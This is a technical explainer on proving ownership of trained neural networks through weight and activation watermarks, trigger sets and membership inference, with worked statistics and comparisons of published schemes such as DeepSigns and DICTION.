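# Protecting trained neural networks with watermarks and membership inference

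## What owners protect, how copies arise and what counts as proof

Model watermarking and membership inference are two ways of finding out where a neural network came from. A model watermark is a signal that the owner plants in a network so that she can recognise copies later. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given example was in its training data. Owners turn to either method when they suspect that someone else's model is their own or derived from it, and when they have to convince a third party of that.

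Owners protect trained models because training costs far more than copying. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, cite a reported figure of over $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, while anyone who obtains the finished files can copy them for almost nothing. Neither watermarking nor membership inference prevents copying. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, assumes that theft can't be ruled out entirely and that the owner therefore needs at least a way to trace a stolen model back to herself.

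### What a trained model consists of

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the training examples. Given an input, each layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the output, which for an image classifier is a probability for each class it can recognise. The activations change with the input but the weights do not. *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) uses this difference to hide an owner's signature.

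A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of them, either the likeliest or a weighted random draw, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

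Much of the evidence in this field comes from the probability a language model gives to a text, because models tend to give higher probability to text from their training data.

Anyone who holds the weights can change them. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, usually to adapt the model to a task. Pruning deletes weights, units or whole layers that contribute little. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision to save memory, and merging combines the weights of several models into one. These are all ordinary practices, and any of them can damage a watermark unintentionally. LeafBench, the test collection in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), covers 13 ways of modifying a model, across 149 models derived from seven base models. Some of these, such as adding a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), change the model's behaviour but not its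 weights.

A derived model, one that somebody made from the owner's model, can be changed a great deal and still show its ancestry to someone who has the weights. Llemma, a model for mathematics, was made by training Llama 2, the owner's model in this example, on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) could still establish the relationship in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. An independent model is one made without any use of the owner's model. A model that the owner is testing is called a suspect model until she has her evidence.

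### How much of the suspect an owner can see

With white-box access, the owner has the suspect model's weights and can compute its activations. With grey-box access, the owner sees its output probabilities, and with black-box access, only its answers.

Grey-box access is often incomplete in practice. Commercial interfaces that return token probabilities do so only for the most likely candidates, typically 20 per step according to *Auditing the Judge* (2026), so an owner may not be able to get the probability of an unlikely word in her own text. Anthropic's public interface for its Claude models returned no token probabilities when *LLMbench* (2026) appeared. In the scenario of *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the owner sees only the suspect model's final text, without its probabilities, system prompt, sampling settings or training details.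 She does have full access to her own model and can use it to prepare her questions.

The literature uses these terms loosely. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) applies "black-box" to a set-up in which the auditor submits any text and receives the probability of each token in it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely mainly on the same probabilities, though they note that an owner could estimate them from the suspect model's answers. As they stand, both tests need grey-box access, which many real services do not give.

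### Four ways a copy arises

**Leaked or stolen weights.** In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a large language model, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early-access customer (Xu, Yue and colleagues, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, 2025). Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the weights that Miqu derives from Llama 2. Weights can also be stolen in break-ins. In early October 2026 intruders got into customer accounts at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. For a limited set of accounts, the breach reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

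Miqu's weights were public, so its owner had white-box access to the copy. A more careful thief keeps the weights on his own servers and sells the model's answers. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes this situation. The thief holds the full weights, may fine-tune, quantise or prune them, and may filter out odd-looking queries, while the owner can only send prompts.

**Open weights used against their licence.** Many developers publish their weights under conditions. Meta, for example, requires products that use its Llama 3 models to carry the notice "Built with Meta Llama 3". Xu and colleagues report that in 2024 the team behind Llama3-V released it without saying that it derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, then withdrew it after public scrutiny. The owner can inspect a suspect model if its weights are public, as they were in that case, but can only send prompts to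 a chat service. She also has to plant any watermark before releasing her own weights, after which anyone can search them for it.

A model can be copied through its query interface by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers call this model extraction. The copier collects inputs similar to the teacher's training data, records the teacher's answers and trains on the pairs, while the teacher's weights stay on the owner's servers. Boenisch distinguishes copiers who want to reproduce the teacher closely, mistakes included, from copiers who only want a model that is good at the same task. The second group leaves less evidence, since shared mistakes are among the better clues. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese firms of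 distilling models this way.

The owner of a model that has been distilled usually has only black-box access to the student. White-box access would be of limited help, because a student that started from its own random weights did not inherit the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent.

**Training data used without permission.** The owner may have a text archive or a labelled image collection but no model. A natural test of whether a suspect model learned from this data is to check whether it gives the owner's examples unusually high probability, which requires grey-box access. For data suspected of being used in fine-tuning, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* also assumes access to the model from before fine-tuning, for comparison.

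### Marks, fingerprints and traces of data

A model watermark can be a string of bits in the weights or activations, which the owner reads back with a secret key. The bit error rate is the share of bits read back wrongly. A watermark can also be a trigger set, a group of secret inputs with assigned answers that only the marked model and its copies should give. The owner can check a trigger set by querying a model, but reading bits from the weights requires access to them.

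A text watermark marks the output of a language model and does not change the weights. In the best-known scheme, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the generating program favours a pseudorandom subset of the vocabulary, and a detector with the key checks whether those tokens appear too often. A thief who runs stolen weights on their own machine can leave that step out. The watermark still matters for distillation, because a model trained on marked text inherits a detectable bias, a property researchers call radioactivity.

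A language model's fingerprint is a secret prompt paired with the response that identifies the model. The word historically covered only features that a model already has, and Liu and colleagues want to keep that meaning. They point out that one paper calls "instructional fingerprinting" what another calls "backdoor watermarking", although the mechanism is the same. Xu and colleagues instead use "fingerprinting" for everything, including planted marks. The evidence differs depending on whether the owner planted the response by training or found it in the unaltered model. A planted response can be arbitrary, which makes a coincidental match unlikely, but planting it alters the model and has to be planned in advance. Using a found response leaves the model unchanged, but the owner then has to show that no unrelated model gives the same response.

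Membership inference needs no mark either. The signal from a single example is often weak, since some texts are easy for any model to predict. Dataset inference pools the signals from many examples to test whether a model learned from a whole dataset. It also takes some preparation. In the best-known version, the owner compares the suspect model's performance on her training data with its performance on similar data that she held back. She has to keep the held-back data private, because a copier who trained on it would erase the difference.

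### The test behind all of them

Each of these methods ends in a comparison that can come out positive by chance. The owner therefore starts from the null hypothesis that the suspect model is independent. She then calculates the p-value, the probability of getting evidence at least as strong as hers if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a limit she fixed beforehand, she rejects the null hypothesis and declares the suspect a copy. Declaring an independent model a copy is a false positive.

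Suppose an owner writes ten nonsense questions, flips a coin for each, and trains her model to answer yes for heads and no for tails. Because the flips are random, an independent model matches each one with probability 1/2 and all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If a suspect model matches all ten flips, the p-value is about 0.001.

Now suppose that a thief has fine-tuned the stolen model, and each planted answer survives with probability 0.9. The owner has to decide how many matches to demand:

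| Matches required out of ten | Independent models that pass | Copies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 9 or more | 1.1% | 26% |
| 8 or more | 5.5% | 7% |

A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer independent models but misses more copies. Asking more questions can reduce both errors. With 100 questions and a threshold of 75, the test wrongly flags about one independent model in 3.5 million and misses about four copies in a million.

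A p-value of 0.001 means that an independent model would score at least as well as the suspect about once in a thousand tests, not that the suspect has a 0.1% chance of being innocent. An owner who runs the ten-question test on a thousand independent models should expect about one perfect score, and if she reports only that one, its p-value is not evidence of copying.

The example is also too easy because the coin guarantees the figure of one half, while real tests have to estimate how often an independent model matches. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports no false matches in 100 queries to each of three unmarked models. The true rates may still be above zero, since a model with a true rate of 3% would show no matches in 100 queries about one time in twenty. The paper therefore calculates an upper limit for each model and uses the highest. It does not pool the results into 0 out of 300,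 because that would assume all three models have the same rate. The resulting rule requires at least 22 matching responses out of 100. It also assumes that the responses are roughly independent, which would not hold for a set of near-identical prompts.

"Independent" means different things in different tests. For Kuditipudi and colleagues, a model is independent if it has no connection with the random order in which the owner shuffled her training data. Zhu and colleagues use the random numbers from which training started, so two models can share all their data and still count as independent. Both tests derive their false-positive rate from randomness that was part of the owner's training run. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) has no such randomness to use. It tests whether the suspect's answers are more like those of the owner's model than those of comparable control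 models. For a French-language model that writes Python code, the ideal controls would be other French models that write Python. A low p-value then shows only that the suspect is closer to the owner's model than to the controls. This is weaker evidence of copying, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative.

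### What a mark has to do

Rouhani and colleagues listed eight requirements for a watermark, and Boenisch's list is nearly the same. Apart from low cost and wide applicability, they are:

- Fidelity: the marked model does its ordinary work as well as before.
- Reliability: the owner's key finds the mark in nearly every copy.
- Robustness: the mark survives fine-tuning, pruning and attempts to write over it.
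- Integrity: independent models almost never seem to carry the mark.
- Capacity: the mark holds enough information, such as a signature naming the owner.
- Security: the mark leaves no trace by which an outsider could find it.

Reliability and integrity can conflict. Boenisch observes that a detector that reported a copy every time would be perfectly reliable but would accuse every honest developer with a similar model. The terms also vary between papers, and Xu and colleagues use "reliability" to mean that unrelated models do not match, which Rouhani and colleagues call integrity. Capacity is the amount of information a mark carries. A mark that carries no information beyond its own presence is enough for an owner to identify a model as hers, while one that carries a serial number also lets her identify which customer leaked it.

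Robustness and security matter because copiers try to defeat the watermark. Removal erases the mark, and overwriting puts another on top of it. Evasion leaves the mark in place but keeps it from showing when the owner queries the model, for instance by filtering the queries. Integrity can also be attacked, and here the dishonest party may be the accuser. Forgery means inventing a mark that a given model seems to carry, and a false claim means claiming an independent model as one's own.

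Which evidence is open to an owner depends on the case and on her access:

| Case | Access the owner can expect | Evidence she can use |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked or stolen weights, posted publicly | White-box | Signature in weights or activations; comparison of weights; trigger set or fingerprint |
| Leaked or stolen weights, run as a service | Black-box, sometimes grey-box | Trigger set for a classifier; planted or found fingerprint for a language model |
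| Open weights used against their licence | White-box if the suspect's weights are public, otherwise black-box or grey-box | Mark planted before release; comparison of weights; found fingerprint; training-order test if token probabilities are available |
| Model distilled through its query interface | Mostly black-box | Radioactive text watermark; trigger set, if the student picks it up |
| Training data used without permission | Grey-box for the stronger tests, black-box for weaker ones | Membership inference, pooled into dataset inference |

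## Writing a signature into weights and activations

An owner who expects white-box access to a suspect model can write a signature into her own network's weights or activations. Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022), in *DICTION*, point out that white-box watermarks share two steps. The owner selects some of the network's values, such as weights or activations, and then converts them into bits. Both steps depend on secrets that only she holds.

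### Bits in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) published the first watermarking scheme for neural networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. They marked a convolutional layer, the kind that image classifiers use to find local patterns. Such a layer holds many filters, which are small blocks of weights. Reordering the filters doesn't change the network's output as long as the next layer is reordered to match, so the researchers averaged over all the filters to get a list of M numbers, w, that doesn't depend on their order. M was 576, 1,152 or 2,304 in the three layers they tried.

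The key is a matrix X with one row for each bit of the signature and M random numbers in each row. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each number in the row by the matching number in w and adds the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

Every network yields some string of bits when read this way. To make hers yield the string she has chosen, the owner adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

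total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

penalty = −Σⱼ [ bⱼ ln yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) ln(1 − yⱼ) ], with yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ)

Here bⱼ is the bit she wants in position j, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as the sum becomes more positive if the bit should be 1, or more negative if it should be 0. Training changes the weights but not the key. The factor λ, which Uchida and colleagues set to 0.01, keeps the penalty from interfering too much with the network's main task. The method relies on networks having more weights than they need. Many different settings of the weights perform the task about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that encodes the signature.

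The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. A network with a 256-bit mark misclassified 7.97% of the test images, against 8.04% for the same network without one. When they tied each bit to a single weight, the error rose to 8.21% and a peak appeared in the distribution of the weights, which could reveal the mark. A key with random rows spread each bit over all the weights and left their distribution much as before, although other researchers later found ways to detect this mark too.

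They also tried pushing the weights of a finished network towards the signature without also training on the photographs. A weak push left 32% of the bits wrong. A push ten times as strong got every bit right but raised the test error to 10.57%. Adding the signature during a second round of ordinary training worked well, with an error of 7.70% against 7.66% for the same training without a signature. An owner can therefore train once and give each customer a copy with its own signature.

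The mark largely survived pruning and fine-tuning, but not distillation. Uchida and colleagues removed the smallest 65% of the marked layer's weights without causing any bit errors, and with 80% removed, only 2 of the 256 bits were wrong. Fine-tuning caused no errors, even when they had marked the network on one image collection and fine-tuned it on another. In the same group's follow-up, *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a distilled student network that started from random weights had 54% of the bits wrong, no better than guessing.

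Overwriting was a more serious problem, because a thief can do it to the stolen weights themselves. In the follow-up, the researchers played a thief who knows which layer carries the mark and trains a second signature into it with a key of his own. These are the shares of the owner's 256 bits that then came out wrong:

| Bits the thief adds | Layer with M = 576 | Layer with M = 1,152 | Layer with M = 2,304 |
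|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 30.9% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| 512 | 41.0% | 23.8% | 6.6% |
| 1,024 | 51.1% | 42.9% | 19.9% |
| 2,048 | 52.7% | 50.7% | 35.5% |

In the two larger layers, the test error stayed below 8% throughout, so the attack barely reduced accuracy. The damage depends mostly on how many bits the thief adds relative to the number of weights available.

### Bits in the activations

DeepSigns puts the signature into the activations, which change with the input. Rouhani and colleagues argued that this leaves more room for a mark. A thief looking for the mark also has to guess which inputs to use.

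DeepSigns writes a signature into the activations of one layer of an image classifier, usually the second to last. Each image produces a list of M activations at that layer, and images of the same class tend to produce similar lists. DeepSigns treats the lists from each class as a Gaussian cloud, a cluster that is densest at its centre and thins out in all directions. The centre of each cloud, μ, is the average list of activations for that class, and DeepSigns stores the signature's bits in these centres.

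The owner picks s of the classes at random and draws N random bits for each. She then draws a secret matrix A with M rows and N columns, taking every entry from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Multiplying the centre of class k by column j of A gives a single number, and

G(k, j) = σ(μₖ · column j of A)

The bit is 1 if G is above 0.5, which happens when the product is positive. So far, this is the same as Uchida's method for reading the bits, except that a class centre replaces the averaged weights.

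Next she fine-tunes the network with two terms added to the ordinary classification loss. One of them tidies the clouds:

loss₁ = λ₁ ( Σ ‖μᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖² − Σ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² )

T is the set of classes that carry bits, and fᵢ(x) is the list of activations for an image x of class i. The left-hand sum runs over the classes i in T. It shrinks when a class's activations gather closely round their centre. The right-hand sum runs over pairs with i in T and j outside it, and because of the minus sign the loss falls as the marked centres move away from the others. Tight, well-separated clouds let the owner estimate a centre from few images. (In the preprint, the term pulls each activation towards its own centre and pushes it away from every other centre.) The other term writes the signature:

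loss₂ = −λ₂ Σⱼ Σₖ [ bₖⱼ ln G(k, j) + (1 − bₖⱼ) ln(1 − G(k, j)) ]

This is Uchida's penalty summed over the N bits and the s marked classes. Rouhani and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.01. According to the preprint, a large λ₁ can reduce accuracy, while a very small one does not gather the activations into Gaussian clusters.

To read the mark, the owner needs her list of marked classes, the matrix A and some training images from those classes (Rouhani and colleagues used about 1% of the training data). She runs the images through the suspect model, averages the activations for each marked class, multiplies the averages by A and compares the resulting bits with her signature. DeepSigns counts the suspect as a copy if the bit error rate is zero in at least one marked layer. The paper describes this as querying a remote service, but few services would return activations from a hidden layer,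 so in practice she needs the weights.

### A reading by hand

Suppose the layer has only four units, one class carries three bits, and the average activation over the owner's images is (0.5, −0.2, 0.8, 0.1).

| Column of A | Product with the average activation | σ | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.3, −0.4, 0.6) | 0.50 − 0.06 − 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.18 | 0.54 | 1 |
| (−0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 1.1) | −0.35 − 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.11 = −0.18 | 0.46 | 0 |
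| (0.2, −1.2, 0.9, −0.5) | 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.72 − 0.05 = 1.01 | 0.73 | 1 |

The bits read from the model are 1, 0, 1. The third is fairly safe, but the other two are not. If fine-tuning moved the first activation from 0.5 to 0.3, the first product would fall to −0.02 and its bit would flip. The other bits would not change, so the owner's bit error rate would be one in three. Continued training on loss₂ would push the products further from zero and make such flips less likely.

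She can also read three bits from an unrelated model this way, but they match her random signature only by chance, like the answers in the coin-flip test. All n bits match with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for three bits. This argument holds only if she fixed the signature and the matrix before seeing the model, because an accuser who chooses the matrix afterward can extract any string he wants from the model.

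In two of the three image networks used to evaluate DeepSigns, each marked class carried N = 4 bits, so the full signature had s × 4 bits. Rouhani and colleagues don't give s, the number of marked classes, for these tests. If only one class was marked, an unrelated model would match the signature once in 16 tries, which is far too often to accuse anyone. If all ten were, the chance would be about 1 in a trillion. The preprint's description of the algorithm refers to one target class. The demonstration code that Rouhani and colleagues released for handwritten digits also marks one class, but with 16 bits, which would lower the chance to 1 in 65,536.

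Longer marks can also be recognized after more of their bits have been damaged. With 128 bits, an owner could accept up to 36 wrong ones and still falsely accuse fewer than one independent model in a million. With four bits, she can't accept even one error, because an unrelated model matches at least three of the four 31% of the time.

### How DeepSigns did in its own tests

Rouhani and colleagues marked the hidden layers of three image classifiers and then fine-tuned each without the two extra loss terms for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data). In the table, MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

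| Network | Bits per class | Accuracy before marking | After marking | After 200 epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 4 | 98.54% | 98.13% | 98.18% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 78.47% | 80.70% | 78.89% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 91.42% | 92.02% | 91.8% |

The owner read every bit correctly in every case, with results averaged over ten runs. Marking didn't hurt accuracy much, and both CIFAR-10 networks became more accurate, probably because the extra terms discouraged them from memorising their training images. The MNIST layer could hold 64 bits per class and the CIFAR-10 layers 128. With longer signatures, accuracy fell and reading errors appeared.

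In the published version, the small CIFAR-10 network had 78.89% accuracy after fine-tuning, and the signature still had no bit errors. The preprint reported 59.9% accuracy for the same test, which would have made the test nearly worthless, since a thief wants a model that still works and a mark that survives only in a ruined one is little use to the owner against him. A milder objection still applies, which is that the researchers fine-tuned at the learning rate from the end of the original training, when the steps are smallest, and a thief could take larger ones.

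The marks also withstood pruning well, though the exact limit is somewhat unclear. Rouhani and colleagues report that the marks survived the removal of up to 90% of the weights for MNIST and 99% for CIFAR-10. But in their comparison with Uchida's method, they give a limit of 80% for the wide residual network, against 65% for Uchida's. Pruning that damaged a mark also reduced the network's accuracy.

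DeepSigns tests overwriting by having the thief attack the watermarked layer with a new key, and it recovers the original signature without errors at all four signature lengths. It compares this with error rates of 0.31, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.53 for the weight watermark, which match the results the Uchida group published for its smallest layer. The group's largest layer lost only 0.4% of its bits to a 256-bit overwrite and 35.5% at the worst setting. DeepSigns still does better, but by less than its comparison suggests.

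Even with the 31% bit error rate, the mark is still strong evidence of copying, but the owner needs error correction to recover its message. An unrelated model would get about 50% of the bits wrong. Uchida's 256-bit mark with 31% errors has 79 wrong bits, and an unrelated model would have that few less than once in a billion tries.

Rouhani and colleagues did not test the hidden-layer mark for false positives. They queried six unmarked models, but only for their separate output-layer mark, which uses secret test images. For hidden layers, the preprint refers readers to the fine-tuning results, which come from marked models and so can't show how often an unmarked one would pass. The 2⁻ⁿ calculation can substitute for the missing test if n is large enough.

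### Replacing the matrix with a network

Bellafqira and Coatrieux thought the weak point of DeepSigns was its use of real training images as the key. The owner trains the network to treat 1% of its training images in a special way, but the other 99%, which look much the same, pull the activations back to where they would naturally be, so a few epochs of fine-tuning may be enough to undo the mark. The clouds also shift when training continues, so an image may no longer belong to the cloud where the owner first placed it.

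Their scheme, DICTION, uses images of pure noise, with each pixel drawn from a normal distribution. No real photograph looks like this, so the mark doesn't compete with the classifier's ordinary work, and the owner can generate as many key images as she wants from two stored numbers, the mean and the standard deviation. DICTION also replaces the secret matrix with a small neural network, P, that converts activations into bits. The owner trains P together with the model she is marking:

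total loss = ordinary loss + λ [ d(P(activations of the marked model), b) + d(P(activations of the original model), r) ]

The function d measures the distance between two strings, b is the signature and r is a random string. Without the last part of the formula, P could learn to output b for any input, and every model would seem to carry the mark. Wang and colleagues had already used a trained network in this way to read a mark from weights in their scheme RIGA. According to Bellafqira and Coatrieux, RIGA's defence against detection requires about 500 unmarked models for training, which takes an enormous amount of computation when the models are large.

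They tested DICTION and their own implementation of DeepSigns with 256-bit marks. For DeepSigns this meant two classes with 128 bits each. Their fine-tuning was rougher than in the original paper, starting at ten times the final learning rate and returning to the lower rate after 20 epochs. DICTION had no bit errors in any of the tests below. DeepSigns did much worse:

| Network | Wrong bits after fine-tuning (50–150 epochs) | After overwriting with 256 bits | After overwriting with 512 bits |
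|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 51–53% | 43% | 43% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 36–42% | 37% | 43% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21–36% | 9% | 15% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 54–55% | 48% | 41% |

The fine-tuned models stayed accurate. The small CIFAR-10 network, for instance, kept 86–87% accuracy throughout. Fine-tuning is therefore the relevant test against a thief who wants a useful model, and it removed the DeepSigns mark from both MNIST networks.

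The comparison puts DeepSigns at some disadvantage. Bellafqira and Coatrieux had to fill in details that the original paper leaves unclear, such as which data the owner fine-tunes on and whether she reads the activations before or after the step that sets negative values to zero (they chose before). They also embedded 128 bits per class in the MNIST network, twice what Rouhani and colleagues found the layer could hold. LeNet's layer has only 64 activations, and 12.5% of the signature's bits were wrong before any attack.

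The mark in ResNet-18 was still detectable after overwriting, although Bellafqira and Coatrieux describe the marks as completely erased. About 24 of its 256 bits were wrong, and an unrelated model would match that well less than once in 10⁴³ tries. After the longest fine-tuning, 36% of ResNet-18's bits were wrong, but the chance of an unrelated model matching that well is still only roughly 1 in 100,000. The original rule requires every bit to be correct, so the owner would have dropped both cases.

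Unlike DeepSigns, DICTION doesn't give the owner a known false-positive rate. The rate is known in DeepSigns because the signature is independent of the bits extracted from an unrelated model. In DICTION, the owner trains P to produce the signature, using only two models, the marked one and its original. P's output for a third model may match the signature more often than chance. To get a p-value, the owner would have to run P on many independent models with a layer of the same size and count the matches.

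The marks seem hard to find. Bellafqira and Coatrieux trained a detector on 700 marked and 700 unmarked copies of LeNet, but it did no better than guessing on new copies.

### Marks for language models

All of these schemes require training, which is practical for the owner of a small image classifier. In *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider it prohibitive for large language models, especially if each customer receives a differently marked copy. Recent methods therefore change the stored weights without training.

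**Reordering neurons.** A language model consists of a stack of blocks, and each block contains a feed-forward layer, which works as follows:

output = Act(h W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

Here h is the input, Act is a function that the layer applies to each neuron separately, and W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ hold the weights. Each neuron has a column in W₁, an entry in b₁ and a row in W₂. If the owner reorders the neurons and moves each neuron's three parts together, the layer adds up the same terms in a different order and the output stays the same. The order can therefore encode a message. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000! possible orders, enough for about 8,500 bits.

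In *TransMark*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2027) hide a watermark in the feed-forward layers without changing any parameter values or doing extra training. They present the method as lossless, unlike earlier watermarks that degrade the model. Because the mark doesn't change the model's outputs, it can't be detected from them, so the owner needs the suspect model's weights to check for it.

The drawback is that a thief who knows the method can shuffle the neurons again, also at no cost to the model. Luan and colleagues try to make this harder. They use several places where a model tolerates reordering, including the feed-forward neurons, the attention heads (the parallel units with which a block relates tokens to one another) and the dimensions of the embedding, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has at most 33 such slots. The owner encodes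 her identifier with a Reed–Solomon code, a kind of error-correcting code that adds redundant symbols to a message, and stores one symbol in each slot as a particular order. If the identifier has k symbols and the model has n slots, she can recover it as long as

2E + S ≤ n − k

where E is the number of damaged slots she can't locate and S the number she can. With 33 slots and a three-symbol identifier, she could cope with 15 damaged slots in unknown places, or 30 in known ones. The code can't help if the thief reshuffles every slot, although Luan and colleagues designed the encoding so that the owner would almost always notice the tampering. They tested the method on six language models and report minimal effects on performance and strong resistance to removal and forgery.

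To read the order of the neurons, the owner needs her original model. An algorithm pairs each neuron in the suspect model with one in the original so that the overall match is as close as possible. A close match is already good evidence that the suspect derives from her model, whatever the order, so a reordering mark mainly helps her find out which customer's copy leaked. A thief can erase the mark by reshuffling all the neurons, but they will still match those in the original.

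**Using quantities that reordering can't change.** *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds its mark on quantities that stay the same when a thief rewrites a model's weights without changing what the model does. The thief can reorder the weights, or multiply one set by a constant and divide the next set by it. He can also put an invertible matrix into one part of the attention calculation and its inverse into another, so that the two cancel out. According to the researchers, such rewriting can remove marks like Uchida's with little loss of performance.

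The quantity they use comes from attention, in which the model multiplies "queries" by "keys" to decide how much each token should draw on the others. The product stays the same under these rewrites, because the model's behaviour depends on it. The owner computes a matrix of such products, Aₘ, for a chosen set of tokens. She then picks 50 other rows of the embedding table at random, treats between 5 and 20 entries in each as unknowns, and solves for the values that make

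Aₘ × (marked rows, reordered by a secret key)ᵀ = 0

She scales the solutions so that they look like ordinary weights and writes them into the table. This changes at most 1,000 numbers in models with billions of weights, which may be why writing values directly is workable here, even though it reduced the accuracy of the image classifier that Uchida and colleagues tried it on.

To check a suspect model, the owner compares its embedding table with her original to undo any reordering, recomputes Aₘ and tests whether the product is still close to zero. She repeats the calculation with random keys for comparison. A row passes if the true key's result ranks near the top, for example in the best 10%, and she declares a match if enough rows pass. With that cut-off, each row of an unmarked model would pass by chance 10% of the time. If the rows are independent, the chance that 30 of the 50 pass is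 about 6 in 10¹⁸. Guo and colleagues tried cut-offs from 1% to 30%. At 30%, requiring 30 rows to pass would produce a false match for about one unmarked model in 100,000.

They tested the method on Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B, and report that the mark survived fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and all three kinds of rewriting. They report that it also survived collusion, in which several customers compare or average their copies to find and remove the marks. The owner defends against collusion by adding noise to the unmarked rows, so that the differences between two copies don't reveal which rows are marked. In their comparison, EmMark, an earlier mark for compressed language models, withstood only fine-tuning and quantisation.

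*EditMark* (2025) watermarks a model through model editing, which alters selected weights directly, without a training run, so that the model answers particular questions differently. The method is meant for models with open weights, whose users can simply switch off a text watermark. *EditMark* argues that watermarks made by training a model to respond to secret prompts hold few bits and are easy to spot, because the prompts and responses often make no sense together.

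## Planting secret test inputs in a classifier

An owner who can only query a suspect model can check it with a trigger set if she planted one before the model left her hands. A trigger set is a list of secret inputs, such as images for an image classifier, and the labels she chose for them. She submits the inputs as an ordinary customer and counts how many of the answers match her labels. Boenisch describes a rule that requires close to 100% agreement, but much lower agreement can be strong evidence if the owner chose the labels properly.

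### A backdoor for the owner's benefit

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) adapts an attack called a backdoor to watermarking. Someone who controls a network's training can teach it to give wrong labels to a few chosen inputs while it behaves normally on everything else. This works because networks have more weights than their task needs, which weight watermarks also rely on. In the watermarking scheme, the owner installs a backdoor in her own network and keeps the inputs secret.

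Formally, a backdoor consists of a trigger set T and a function that gives each input in T an assigned label. A network carries the backdoor if two conditions hold for some small error rate ε:

P(network's label ≠ correct label) ≤ ε, for ordinary inputs

P(network's label ≠ assigned label) ≤ ε, for inputs in T

Adi and colleagues prove that a backdoor yields a sound watermark if nobody without knowledge of T can remove it with less effort than training a new network. The proof assumes that the backdoor is this hard to remove, so experiments are needed to show whether real backdoors are.

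The researchers made their trigger set from 100 abstract images and gave each a random class. For example, they labelled one swirl of colour "automobile". During training they added two trigger images to every batch of 100 ordinary ones. Adding four or eight worked less well.

| Image collection | Test accuracy, unmarked | Test accuracy, marked | Trigger labels matched, unmarked | Trigger labels matched, marked |
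|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

The unmarked networks match about as often as random guessing would. The mark costs almost nothing in accuracy.

Adi and colleagues found that a trigger set survives fine-tuning better when the owner plants it from the start of training. They marked some networks this way and others only after ordinary training had finished, then fine-tuned both kinds for as many epochs as the original training. The networks marked from the start kept nearly all their trigger labels. The others lost more, above all on CIFAR-100 when the researchers replaced the output layer with random weights and retrained everything. This helps the owner against a thief who plants his own trigger set, because the thief has to add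 it to a finished network. When the researchers added a second trigger set to a marked network and then fine-tuned it, the original set survived and accuracy on the newer one dropped sharply. Like Rouhani and colleagues, however, they fine-tuned only at the smallest learning rate.

The researchers also adapted marked networks to new image collections. After 20 epochs of training on STL-10, the CIFAR-10 network still gave 72% of the trigger labels. The ImageNet network gave 24% after moving to CIFAR-10, compared with 0.1% by chance. To get these figures, the researchers saved the original output layer and put it back for the check, which an owner who can only query the suspect network can't do.

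### The output layer in DeepSigns

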